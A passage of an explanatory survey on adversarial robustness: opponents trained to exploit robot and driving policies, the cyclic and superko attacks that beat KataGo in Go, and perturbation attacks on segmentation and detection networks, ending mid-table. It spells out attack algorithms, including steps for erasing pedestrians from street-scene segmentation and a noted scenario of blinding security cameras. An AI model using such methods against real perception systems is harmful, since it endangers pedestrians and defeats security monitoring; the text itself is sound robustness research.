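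Researchers have begun to evaluate competing robots by how well an opponent can do when it deliberately targets them. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) measures a policy's weakness this way in a race between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a small field. *X-Box* (2026) trains humanoid robots to box by repeatedly adding counter-strategies to a pool, and reports a 97.6% win rate against the best earlier method. Beating an earlier agent is weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding a targeted opponent, since the victims in the 2019 experiments also beat a range of normal opponents.

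### From robot contests to traffic

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to improve the attacker's reward formula. The model proposes four formulas, an attacker trains briefly with each, and the model picks the best as the starting point for the next round. For Sumo Humans, the final formula rewarded winning, staying upright and unbalancing the victim. The researchers then trained the attacker further on moments when a wrong action would harm the victim most, an approach similar to Lin and colleagues' timed attacks on Atari agents. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

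| Task | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues (2021) | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 91% |
| Merging onto a motorway | 33% | 38% | 60% |
| Leaving a motorway | 28% | 41% | 55% |
| Another car cutting in | 27% | 33% | 54% |

Most of the gain came from the new reward, and the extra training added three to seven percentage points. The attacker sees the victim's observations, which an outsider on a real road would not. In a separate test, the driving agents failed in 39% to 43% of episodes even when nobody interfered with their actions, so the attack may not have caused all the failures in the table.

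An attacker in traffic can make a victim fail without taking part in its task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that influence the victim only through their shared surroundings. A bystander has no access to the victim's reward, so it learns from visible signs of failure such as damage and delay. In simulated driving, these bystanders cut the victims' success rate by 80% on a motorway and 40% at an intersection.

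In driving, an exploitable policy is not necessarily a flawed one, because even the best possible policy may be exploitable when a task depends on cooperation. A careful driver, for example, cannot always avoid someone determined to crash into them. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games for this reason. Czempin and Gleave describe an earlier defence by Kuutti and colleagues that addressed the problem by allowing attacking cars to cause only preventable collisions. It trained the driver against several such attackers at once while keeping its behaviour close to normal driving.

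*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) explains why such a limit matters outside zero-sum games, where an attacker rewarded only for the victim's losses may wreck the game for both players and leave the victim nothing to learn from. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) found that a driving agent performed better after training on dangerous situations it could escape than after training on unrestricted attacks. The full method, which also matched situations to the agent's current ability, reached the target crash rate in 40.6% fewer training steps than ordinary adversarial training.

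## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

The simulated robots that lost to opponents lying on the ground were not especially skilful, so better training might have fixed this weakness. Go is a harder test because the best programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, with programs that won more than 97% of games against it at a superhuman setting. Most amateurs can beat these attacking programs.

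In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and removes it from the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

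### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible next move a probability, and the value head estimates who will win. KataGo then reads ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. From the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move c with the highest

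V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after move c, for the player choosing the move. The policy head supplies the probability p(c), n(c) counts the positions examined after c, N counts all positions in the tree from this point on, and α is a constant.

Suppose N is 101 and α is 1. Move A has an average value of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 60 examined positions, so it scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 10/61 = 0.68. Move B has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and 19 examined positions, so it scores 0.70. The search explores B next, although A has the higher average value. An untried move with an estimated value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.001 scores only 0.51. The search may therefore take a long time to find a strong reply that the network wrongly rates as very unlikely.

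KataGo is stronger with search than with its network alone. During training, it plays against itself using search, then adjusts the network's policy head to predict the moves the search chose and the value head to predict the winner. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without search, and that KataGo is superhuman once it searches more than about 128 positions per move.

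### Training against a frozen victim

A program that trains by self-play can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, but an attacker needs to predict the victim's replies, so Wang and colleagues changed the tree search. On its own turns, the attacker chooses moves with a formula like the one above. On KataGo's turns, it draws a move from KataGo's policy head. This underestimates KataGo's strength when it searches, but running KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree would multiply the computation by the number of positions KataGo examines.

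The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights. Its own network therefore starts from random weights, and it trains only on its own turns, since the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. A random beginner loses almost every game to a strong program, which would normally teach it very little. Two features of the training help:

- The network also learns to predict details such as which player will own each point, so it can learn from lost games.
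- The attacker first faces early, weak versions of KataGo. It moves on to a stronger version when it wins more than half of its games.

For the final version of KataGo, Wang and colleagues also increased the search in stages, up to 131,072 positions per move. The attacker had to win 75% of games at each of these later stages before moving on.

### Winning by two passes

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics card, or 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo. The attacker secured one corner and scattered weak stones across the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the computer awarded the attacker the win.

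The result depends on how the game is scored. Human players agree at the end of a game which stones are hopeless and remove them before scoring. These tests used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, which removes such stones only if the surrounding groups are certain to survive whatever the opponent plays. An empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player, so a few stray stones can lose KataGo a large territory that it could easily have secured by playing on.

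KataGo's pass was a real mistake under the rules it was using, even though it had already won under human conventions. Wang and colleagues say they had switched off the features that make KataGo play by those conventions. KataGo had also trained under many rule sets, with the current rules given to its network as an input, and the rules in these tests were at least as common in its training as any other combination.

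The passing attack is still weak evidence about superhuman play, because KataGo played these games without search. When KataGo searched just eight positions per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, although a more compute-intensive attack that simulates KataGo's search raised it to 88%.

Wang and colleagues then removed the scoring dispute by patching KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The patched version was about as strong as before in ordinary games and won all 1,000 games against the passing attacker.

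The patch also created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so neither player should move there. A separate attacker learned to set up such positions and beat the patched program, which had to keep playing when it should have passed. That attacker lost to the original KataGo.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Repeating the main attack against the patched program produced a different strategy, the cyclic attack. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The invented position below shows the idea. B stands for KataGo's stones, W for the attacker's and a dot for an empty point. White's outer stones belong to safe groups, and White also holds the points just beyond the diagram.

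```
W W W W W W W
W B B B B B W
W B W W W B W
W B W . W B W
W B W W W B W
. B B B B B W
W W W . W W W
```

The black ring has 16 stones and two liberties, both on its outer side. The eight white stones inside it have one liberty, the point in the centre. If White fills one of the outer liberties, Black has to play in the centre, capturing the eight white stones, to save the ring. If Black plays elsewhere, White fills the other outer liberty and captures the ring. A beginner can work this out by counting liberties.

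In the games it lost, KataGo usually predicted a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game. Its prediction often changed only one move before White captured the ring.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, discusses the error in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group normally survives if it has two eyes, which are enclosed empty points that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false, and gives no protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule can fail when a group loops back on itself, because the loop may connect stones that would otherwise be cut off. Wu thinks the network has learned rules that work for ordinary groups and applies them to rings, which are very rare in its training games.

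Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that were identical except for one stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 responded very differently. Later training on ring positions changed the activity of similar channels. These results identify a part of the network involved in the error, but not what calculation goes wrong there.

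### Search as a defence

The cyclic attacker searched 600 positions per move in the games below. The first two rows cover games against the patched KataGo, and the last two cover games against the original.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker also won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when it searched 4,096 positions per move, so the patch did not cause the weakness. KataGo's results improve slowly with more search. The attacker still won most of its games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. That test included only 50 games, so the true win rate could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower.

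Letting the attacker search more than 600 positions per move did not help it and may have made it play worse. The attacker does not win by reading further ahead than KataGo.

The cyclic attack took much more computing to train than the passing attack. It used 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, mainly because KataGo searched so heavily in the later practice games. An earlier version trained with about half as much computing already won 94% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

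### Other programs and human players

The attacker trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low partly because the attacker's search still simulated KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponent. A player this weak would normally win almost no games against either program.

People can adapt the trick better than the attacking program can. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the program's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other people later used the trick against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is private. An attacker can therefore find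 a weakness in a public program and use it against one whose code they can't examine.

Pelrine won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Without such a trick, the best human players need extra stones to beat KataGo. 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that filled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

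Amateurs beat the cyclic attacker because they do not make the error it exploits. Its training rewarded only wins against KataGo, not sound play against opponents who watch their liberties. The results form a cycle like the one among the robots, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the attacker.

### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, partly against the new networks. It won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when KataGo searched 100,000, still by capturing rings of stones.

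In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more training, along with two others. They wanted a program that avoids game-losing mistakes a person wouldn't make, takes a lot of computation to attack, and can overcome its weaknesses by searching more. The table gives their main results.

| Defended program | Attacker | Positions the program searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
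|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
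| Vision transformer | Original cyclic attacker | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

By then, KataGo's developers had added positions found by online players to its training, which raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. The December 2023 network had more than twice as much of this training as the one from May. It never lost to the original attacker, but retraining the attacker made the cyclic attack work again. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that the retrained attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when this network searched 65,536 positions per move.

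In February 2024, KataGo's developers also added positions from the latest attacks to its training data. Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker again, and it beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, using larger, more elongated rings. This attacker and the previous one were trained differently, so the win rate is not evidence that the extra training made KataGo weaker.

The gift attack does not use rings. It exploits the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position:

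1. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones.
2. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back.
3. That capture would repeat an earlier position, so the rule forbids it.
4. One of the attacker's groups, which had seemed lost, survives.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, Wu reports that KataGo's predictions in these positions do not change when the superko rule changes. The network receives the rule as an input but has not learned that it matters here. The same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects misjudged rings.

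### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had trained mostly on positions chosen by hand. Tseng and colleagues instead alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each defence phase, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its normal play. They stopped each defence phase when KataGo's win rate levelled off, then trained the attacker against the new version.

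After nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the attackers it had already met, including the earlier ones, probably because its training data still included games from every round. This avoided the forgetting that Gleave and colleagues found when they retrained their robots, but KataGo was still vulnerable to new attackers. The final attacker used 26% as much computing as the defended program and won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

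Every attacker in the nine rounds captured rings, but the rings varied in size, position and the shape of the group inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but training KataGo on some of them protected it poorly against others.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker without using the intermediate versions, which an outsider would not have. Trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, it won 81% of games at 512 positions. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of the researchers' website, describes how the attacker gets KataGo to build bamboo joints, pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. These shapes are usually strong and efficient, but in these games they become part of a ring.

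This attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions, and training it further hardly helped. By contrast, the original KataGo quickly became vulnerable at high search once the first cyclic attacker could beat it at low search. Repeated training therefore made the program harder to attack, especially when combined with search. The program still did not meet the stricter standard, because the final attacker could make it lose groups that a person would have saved.

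The computing needed to find attacks currently limits how far this approach can go. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that producing varied attacks with less computing could make a much larger training collection possible.

### Changing the network

All the programs known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack probably used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. A large ring can extend across much of the board, so such a network might judge its parts separately and miss that they form a loop. Wu had suggested that convolution might explain the vulnerability, even though KataGo's designers had already added steps that combine information from the whole board.

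To test whether convolution causes this weakness, Tseng and colleagues used self-play alone to train a vision transformer, a network whose attention mechanism can relate any two points on the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players when searching 32,768 positions per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. It also misjudged rings, even on boards as small as 11 × 11. The original attacker won a few games without training against it, and a retrained attacker won 78% of its games. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

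*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. The researchers trained ResTNet and a purely convolutional network with the same number of blocks on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against the original cyclic attacker, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of these games and ResTNet lost 23.91%.

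ResTNet also judged more accurately which stones in the rings would survive, which probably explains its better results. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against ResTNet. KataGo's May 2023 network looked safe in a similar test until Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker.

KataGo itself has now adopted transformer models. Its training log records the first official version with them on 29 July 2026 and their addition to the main training run on 25 August. By mid-September, KataGo's strongest reliably rated network was a transformer. The log measures progress by games between KataGo networks, which do not test resistance to an opponent trained to exploit them. The results of Tseng and colleagues give little reason to expect the new design to remove the weakness by itself.

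In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. The number of possible cases multiplies with the ring's size, eyes and liberties and with the groups around it, so some combination can always be missing from the training data.

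### From Go to other AI systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most other fields. KataGo plays far better than people, while many image and language systems had struggled to match them. An attacker in Go can make only legal moves, and in a zero-sum game, making a program more robust need not make it play worse. The developers also knew exactly which weakness to fix. If defences fail under these conditions, Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings.

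Professionals and enthusiasts had studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their attack. A long record of good performance in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand someone searching for its faults.

But Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A program trained by self-play sees only the positions that it and its copies create, so it can almost entirely miss whole types of position. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the cause and named self-play as a likely remaining one. If they are right, the result may apply less to systems that learn from broader data.

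Ju and colleagues' comparison complicates this explanation. Their convolutional network learned from human games, yet it lost most of the games that began with a ring. Human games presumably contain few rings too, so the shortage of examples may matter more than self-play. Systems trained on other kinds of data can also have rare cases they handle badly, but the Go results don't show how common or serious those cases are.

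Other training methods might also do better. Wang and colleagues suggest training against varied populations of opponents, and using methods that search more directly for an equilibrium, which have produced strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego. They did not test whether these programs resist a dedicated attacker.

The experiments also favour the attacker by keeping the victim program unchanged while the attacker practises. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates the program as attackers probe it. This would not help against an attacker who can practise on a private copy, as anyone can with KataGo.

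Researchers disagree most about whether training on a large enough collection of attacks could fully protect a Go program. Tseng and colleagues think it might, and they found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. Wu expects rare exceptions to remain however many examples developers add, because networks seem to need many examples where a person needs only a few. Nine rounds of training did not settle the question, but they support Wu's point about examples, since KataGo kept losing to new versions of a trick that people can learn to avoid from a short explanation.

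## Street scenes and semantic segmentation

A semantic segmentation network assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian, so it makes hundreds of thousands of predictions at once. An attacker can try to change most of these labels with one perturbation, or to hide a pedestrian by changing a small share of them and leaving the rest alone. Researchers did both in 2017. They took longer to learn how to measure a network's resistance to such attacks, and some networks trained to resist them lost nearly all their accuracy once the attacks improved.

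### Why pixel accuracy is not enough

The simplest score for segmentation is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the correct label. It hardly changes when a small object disappears from the predicted labels. If an image has 90 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian, and an attack makes the network label everything as road, pixel accuracy is still 90%.

Researchers therefore mostly use mean intersection over union (mIoU), which gives every class the same weight. For each class,

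IoU = pixels in the class in both the prediction and the correct map / pixels in the class in either.

In the example, road scores 90/100 = 0.9 and pedestrian scores 0/10 = 0, so the mIoU is 0.45. Papers usually compute it over a whole test set and give it as a percentage.

Like the word error rate for speech, mIoU has no useful gradient. The Houdini loss is one way to address this, but most attacks on segmentation instead raise the training loss averaged over all pixels, which later proved to be a weakness.

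Most of the experiments use two datasets. Cityscapes contains street photographs taken from cars, with 19 classes, and PASCAL VOC contains internet photographs, with 20 kinds of object plus background.

### Erasing pedestrians

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) hid every person in a street scene while keeping the rest of the output plausible. Their attack works as follows:

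1. Run the network on the unaltered image and record the map it predicts.
2. Give each pixel labelled "person" the label of the nearest pixel that has a different one, so that road or pavement fills the gap.
3. Use this edited map as the target, and change the image in small gradient steps towards it, clipping each pixel value to the budget.

By changing each pixel value by at most about 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the attack hid more than 85% of the person pixels and preserved the predictions for more than 97% of the others.

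This attack needs a new computation for every image. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, looked for one perturbation that works on any street scene. They doubted beforehand that one would exist, because each output label depends on a large area of the image and these areas overlap, so an attacker cannot adjust the labels one by one. Their method averages the gradient over all m training images before each step:

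Ξ ← clip( Ξ − α · sign( (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(xₖ + Ξ, target map k) ) ).

Here Ξ is the shared perturbation, α is the step size and L is the loss for the target map.

In one test, Metzen and colleagues used a map of an unrelated street as the target for every image. A perturbation built from 2,975 images made 91.0% of the pixels in new images match this map at a budget of 10, and 60.9% at a budget of 2. Most street scenes have road at the bottom, so some pixels would match without any attack. Metzen and colleagues do not report how many, which makes the lower figure hard to interpret. They suggest that a burglar could use such a perturbation to make a fixed security camera system keep reporting an empty scene.

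In another test, the perturbation had to delete pedestrians from the segmentation map and preserve everything else. Pedestrians cover so few pixels that they barely affect an ordinary average of the loss. When all pixels had equal weight, the perturbation hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the background. When Metzen and colleagues put almost all the weight on the pedestrians, it hid 92% of their pixels and preserved 86% of the background. The damage to the background left the maps patchy, and the researchers acknowledge that a person looking closely would probably become suspicious.

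The same perturbation hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels in CamVid, another set of street scenes. The fixed-scene perturbation transferred only partly to PSPNet, a more accurate network. It reduced PSPNet's mIoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the output had an mIoU of only 9.5% with the scene the attacker wanted. Targeted attacks on classifiers often transfer in the same way, causing errors but not the intended ones.

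All these attacks alter the digital image. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, 2019) describes a physical method that Li and colleagues had demonstrated, in which a semi-transparent sticker on the lens effectively adds the same perturbation to every picture the camera takes.

### One algorithm for pixels and boxes

Faster R-CNN, a common object detector at the time, first proposes several hundred candidate boxes and then classifies each one. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, noticed that segmentation and detection therefore both consist of many classifications on one image. They call each pixel or candidate box a target, and their Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) attacks all the targets together by lowering

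L = Σₙ [ score of target n's correct class − score of its chosen wrong class ].

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Shuffle the list of classes once for the image, so that every class has a wrong class assigned to it. All dog pixels might get "train", for example.
2. Find the targets that the network still labels correctly.
3. For each of these, compute the gradient that raises the wrong class's score and lowers the correct one's, and add the gradients together.
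4. Scale the sum so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5, and add it to the image.
5. Return to line 2, unless no correct targets remain or the limit of 200 steps for segmentation or 150 for detection has been reached.

A target drops out of the sum as soon as the network mislabels it, even if the new label isn't the one the attacker chose. DAG has no fixed perturbation budget, but it stopped after an average of 32 to 54 steps, depending on the network, and the changes stayed too faint to notice.

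An attack on segmentation targets a fixed set of pixels, but perturbing an image leads a detector to propose new boxes, which it may classify correctly. Faster R-CNN normally discards a box that overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than 70%. Xie and colleagues raised this threshold to 90% while computing the attack, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. Any new box was then likely to lie within a few pixels of one they had already attacked.

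The table shows mIoU for segmentation and mean average precision (mAP) for detection. Missed objects and false detections both lower mAP. The last column gives results after Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation.

| Network | Task | No attack | DAG | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN with AlexNet | segmentation | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
| FCN with VGG | segmentation | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |
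| Faster R-CNN with ZFNet | detection | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| Faster R-CNN with VGG | detection | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |

The equally strong shuffled perturbations did almost nothing, so the damage comes from the pattern. The segmentation attack was probably more complete than a score of 4% suggests, because Xie and colleagues did not attack background pixels, and background is one of the 21 classes. If background kept an overlap of 85% and every other class fell to zero, the mean across classes would be 85/21, or about 4%.

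### What did not carry over from classification

In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) compared eight network designs on both collections. They measured what fraction of its normal score each network kept under attack.

Mądry and colleagues had reported that small image classifiers were the most vulnerable, but some of Arnab and colleagues' results for segmentation networks contradicted this. E-Net, whose weights take up 1.5 megabytes, was often about as robust as Dilated-Net, whose weights take up 512.6 megabytes. A network's design mattered more than its size, and networks with shortcut connections between layers were generally more robust.

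Single-step attacks were also unexpectedly strong. At a budget of 32, the single-step attack FGSM left PSPNet with 27.9% of its normal score on PASCAL VOC but only 2.5% on Cityscapes, where it seemed to beat iterative attacks at large budgets. Arnab and colleagues suspected that a property of the street scenes was responsible. Another possible reason is that their iterative attacks ran for too few steps. Their formula gave an attack with a budget of 8 only ten steps, while later researchers used hundreds.

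DeepLab v2 processes each image at three sizes, a common design in segmentation networks, and keeps the most confident label for each pixel. This did not protect it from an attack computed at all three sizes together, which left the complete network with only 21.5% of its score. The design had looked like a defence because an iterative attack computed at half size left the network with 100% of its score at full size, compared with 15.5% under an attack computed at full size.

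Some segmentation networks end with a conditional random field, a step that encourages nearby, similar pixels to share a label. It made networks noticeably more robust to untargeted attacks because it raised the network's average confidence from 95.2% to 99.1%, which shrinks the gradient the attacker relies on. Smoothing away the noise does not explain the robustness, since stronger smoothing did not help. Attacks computed without this step, or aimed at each pixel's least likely class, still worked.

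Arnab and colleagues also tested simple preprocessing as a defense. Random JPEG compression raised DeepLab v2's score under attack from 15.5% to 47.7%. When they averaged the attack's gradient over many random compressions, treating each compression as if it left the image unchanged, the score fell back to 19.7%.

They recommended DeepLab v2 for safety-critical uses because of its "inherent robustness" compared with the other designs. According to Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, early studies like this one led to a mistaken belief that segmentation networks are more robust than classifiers, because the attacks of the time were too weak to show otherwise.

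### Effort wasted on pixels already lost

The usual attack loss for one pixel is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The size of its gradient with respect to the correct class's score is

pull = 1 − p.

If p is the probability the model assigns to a pixel's correct class, a pixel that the attack has already fooled, with p = 0.01, has a weight of 0.99 in the attack's gradient, while a pixel that is still correct, with p = 0.9, has a weight of 0.1. If half the pixels are of each kind, the fooled ones supply about 91% of the total weight, although making them more wrong doesn't help the attacker. This problem doesn't arise with an image classifier, because it assigns only one label per image and the attack is over once that label changes.

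DAG avoids the waste by ignoring fooled pixels. But the network may then label some of them correctly again, because later steps no longer try to keep them wrong. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, change the balance gradually instead. For an image of N pixels, their loss at step t of T is

L = (1/N) [ (1 − λ) · Σ loss of correct pixels + λ · Σ loss of fooled pixels ], with λ = (t − 1)/(2T).

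At the start λ is zero, so only correctly classified pixels count. By the end it is almost 0.5, which gives correctly and incorrectly classified pixels nearly equal weight. DAG's rule corresponds to keeping λ at zero throughout.

SegPGD treats all correct pixels alike, whether the network is sure of them or not. CosPGD, which Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper published in 2024, uses a sliding scale. As Matyasko and colleagues describe it, each pixel's loss has the weight

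wᵢ = cos(original output for pixel i, current output for pixel i).

Suppose there are two classes and the original output for a pixel was (0.9, 0.1). The weight is 0.99 if the output is now (0.8, 0.2), but only 0.22 if it has flipped to (0.1, 0.9).

TsallisPGD replaces the cross-entropy with a family of losses controlled by a number q:

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q).

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. For other values of q, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by p^(1−q), so the pull becomes p^(1−q) · (1 − p). For q below 1, the pull is strongest at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q). The attack therefore concentrates on pixels with a probability near 0.75 when q = −2, and near 0.5 when q = 0.

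The table gives the pull of three example pixels. Only the proportions within a row matter, because the attack uses just the sign of the combined gradient.

| Loss | Fooled (p = 0.01) | Narrowly correct (p = 0.6) | Safely correct (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.000001 | 0.086 | 0.073 |
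| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Matyasko and colleagues found that the best q varied with the dataset, the network and the budget, so they raise q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. They chose this schedule using separate validation images.

Running several attacks and combining their results also addresses this uncertainty. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) introduces the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which combines three attacks. The first uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between the prediction and the correct label. The second uses a masked cross-entropy, which limits the influence of pixels already fooled, and the third uses a balanced version of this loss aimed at mIoU. Across six networks and several perturbation budgets, SEA lowered the networks'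 scores more than SegPGD and CosPGD did, with one exception.

### Supposedly robust networks, tested again

Some defended networks did much worse when the same attack ran for more steps. Gu and colleagues retested a PSPNet trained with DDCAT, an adversarial training method from 2021. Its mIoU on PASCAL VOC was 28.46% after ten steps of ordinary PGD and 10.51% after 100. Another PSPNet, which they had trained on three-step PGD attacks, fell from 28.79% to 3.95% on Cityscapes. Both tests used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

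Matyasko and colleagues then compared six losses under identical conditions, with 300 steps and automatic step sizes. The table lists the mIoU of the networks, all adversarially trained. ADE20K contains varied scenes and has many more classes.

| Network, training and data | Budget | No attack | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen–Shannon | Masked | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
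| PSPNet, DDCAT, Cityscapes | 1/255 | 64.7 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| PSPNet, DDCAT, VOC | 1/255 | 76.9 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| UPerNet, PIR-AT, VOC | 8/255 | 75.2 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 |
| UPerNet, PIR-AT, VOC | 12/255 | 75.2 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| UPerNet, PIR-AT, ADE20K | 8/255 | 31.8 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

The DDCAT networks have almost no resistance to perturbations of 1/255, a single brightness level. Even an attack using plain cross-entropy did more damage here than Gu and colleagues' 100-step attack did with eight times the budget, although differences in the test images and trained weights may explain part of the gap.

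Replacing plain cross-entropy with another loss brings most of the gain, and the choice of replacement matters less. TsallisPGD had the best average rank across 21 combinations of network, data and budget, and had the lowest mIoU, or tied for it, in 13 of them. Its lead was often a few tenths of a point.

No single loss exposes every weakness, which supports the idea behind SEA. On PASCAL VOC at 12/255, the best attack with a single value of q reduced UPerNet's mIoU to 10.2%, and combining attacks with several values of q reduced it to 7.3%.

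### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training is also the main defence for segmentation. Gu and colleagues split each training batch in two, attacked one half and trained on both. The table gives mIoU for PSPNet on clean images and on images attacked with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
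| Ordinary | 76.64 | 3.37 | 73.98 | 0.27 |
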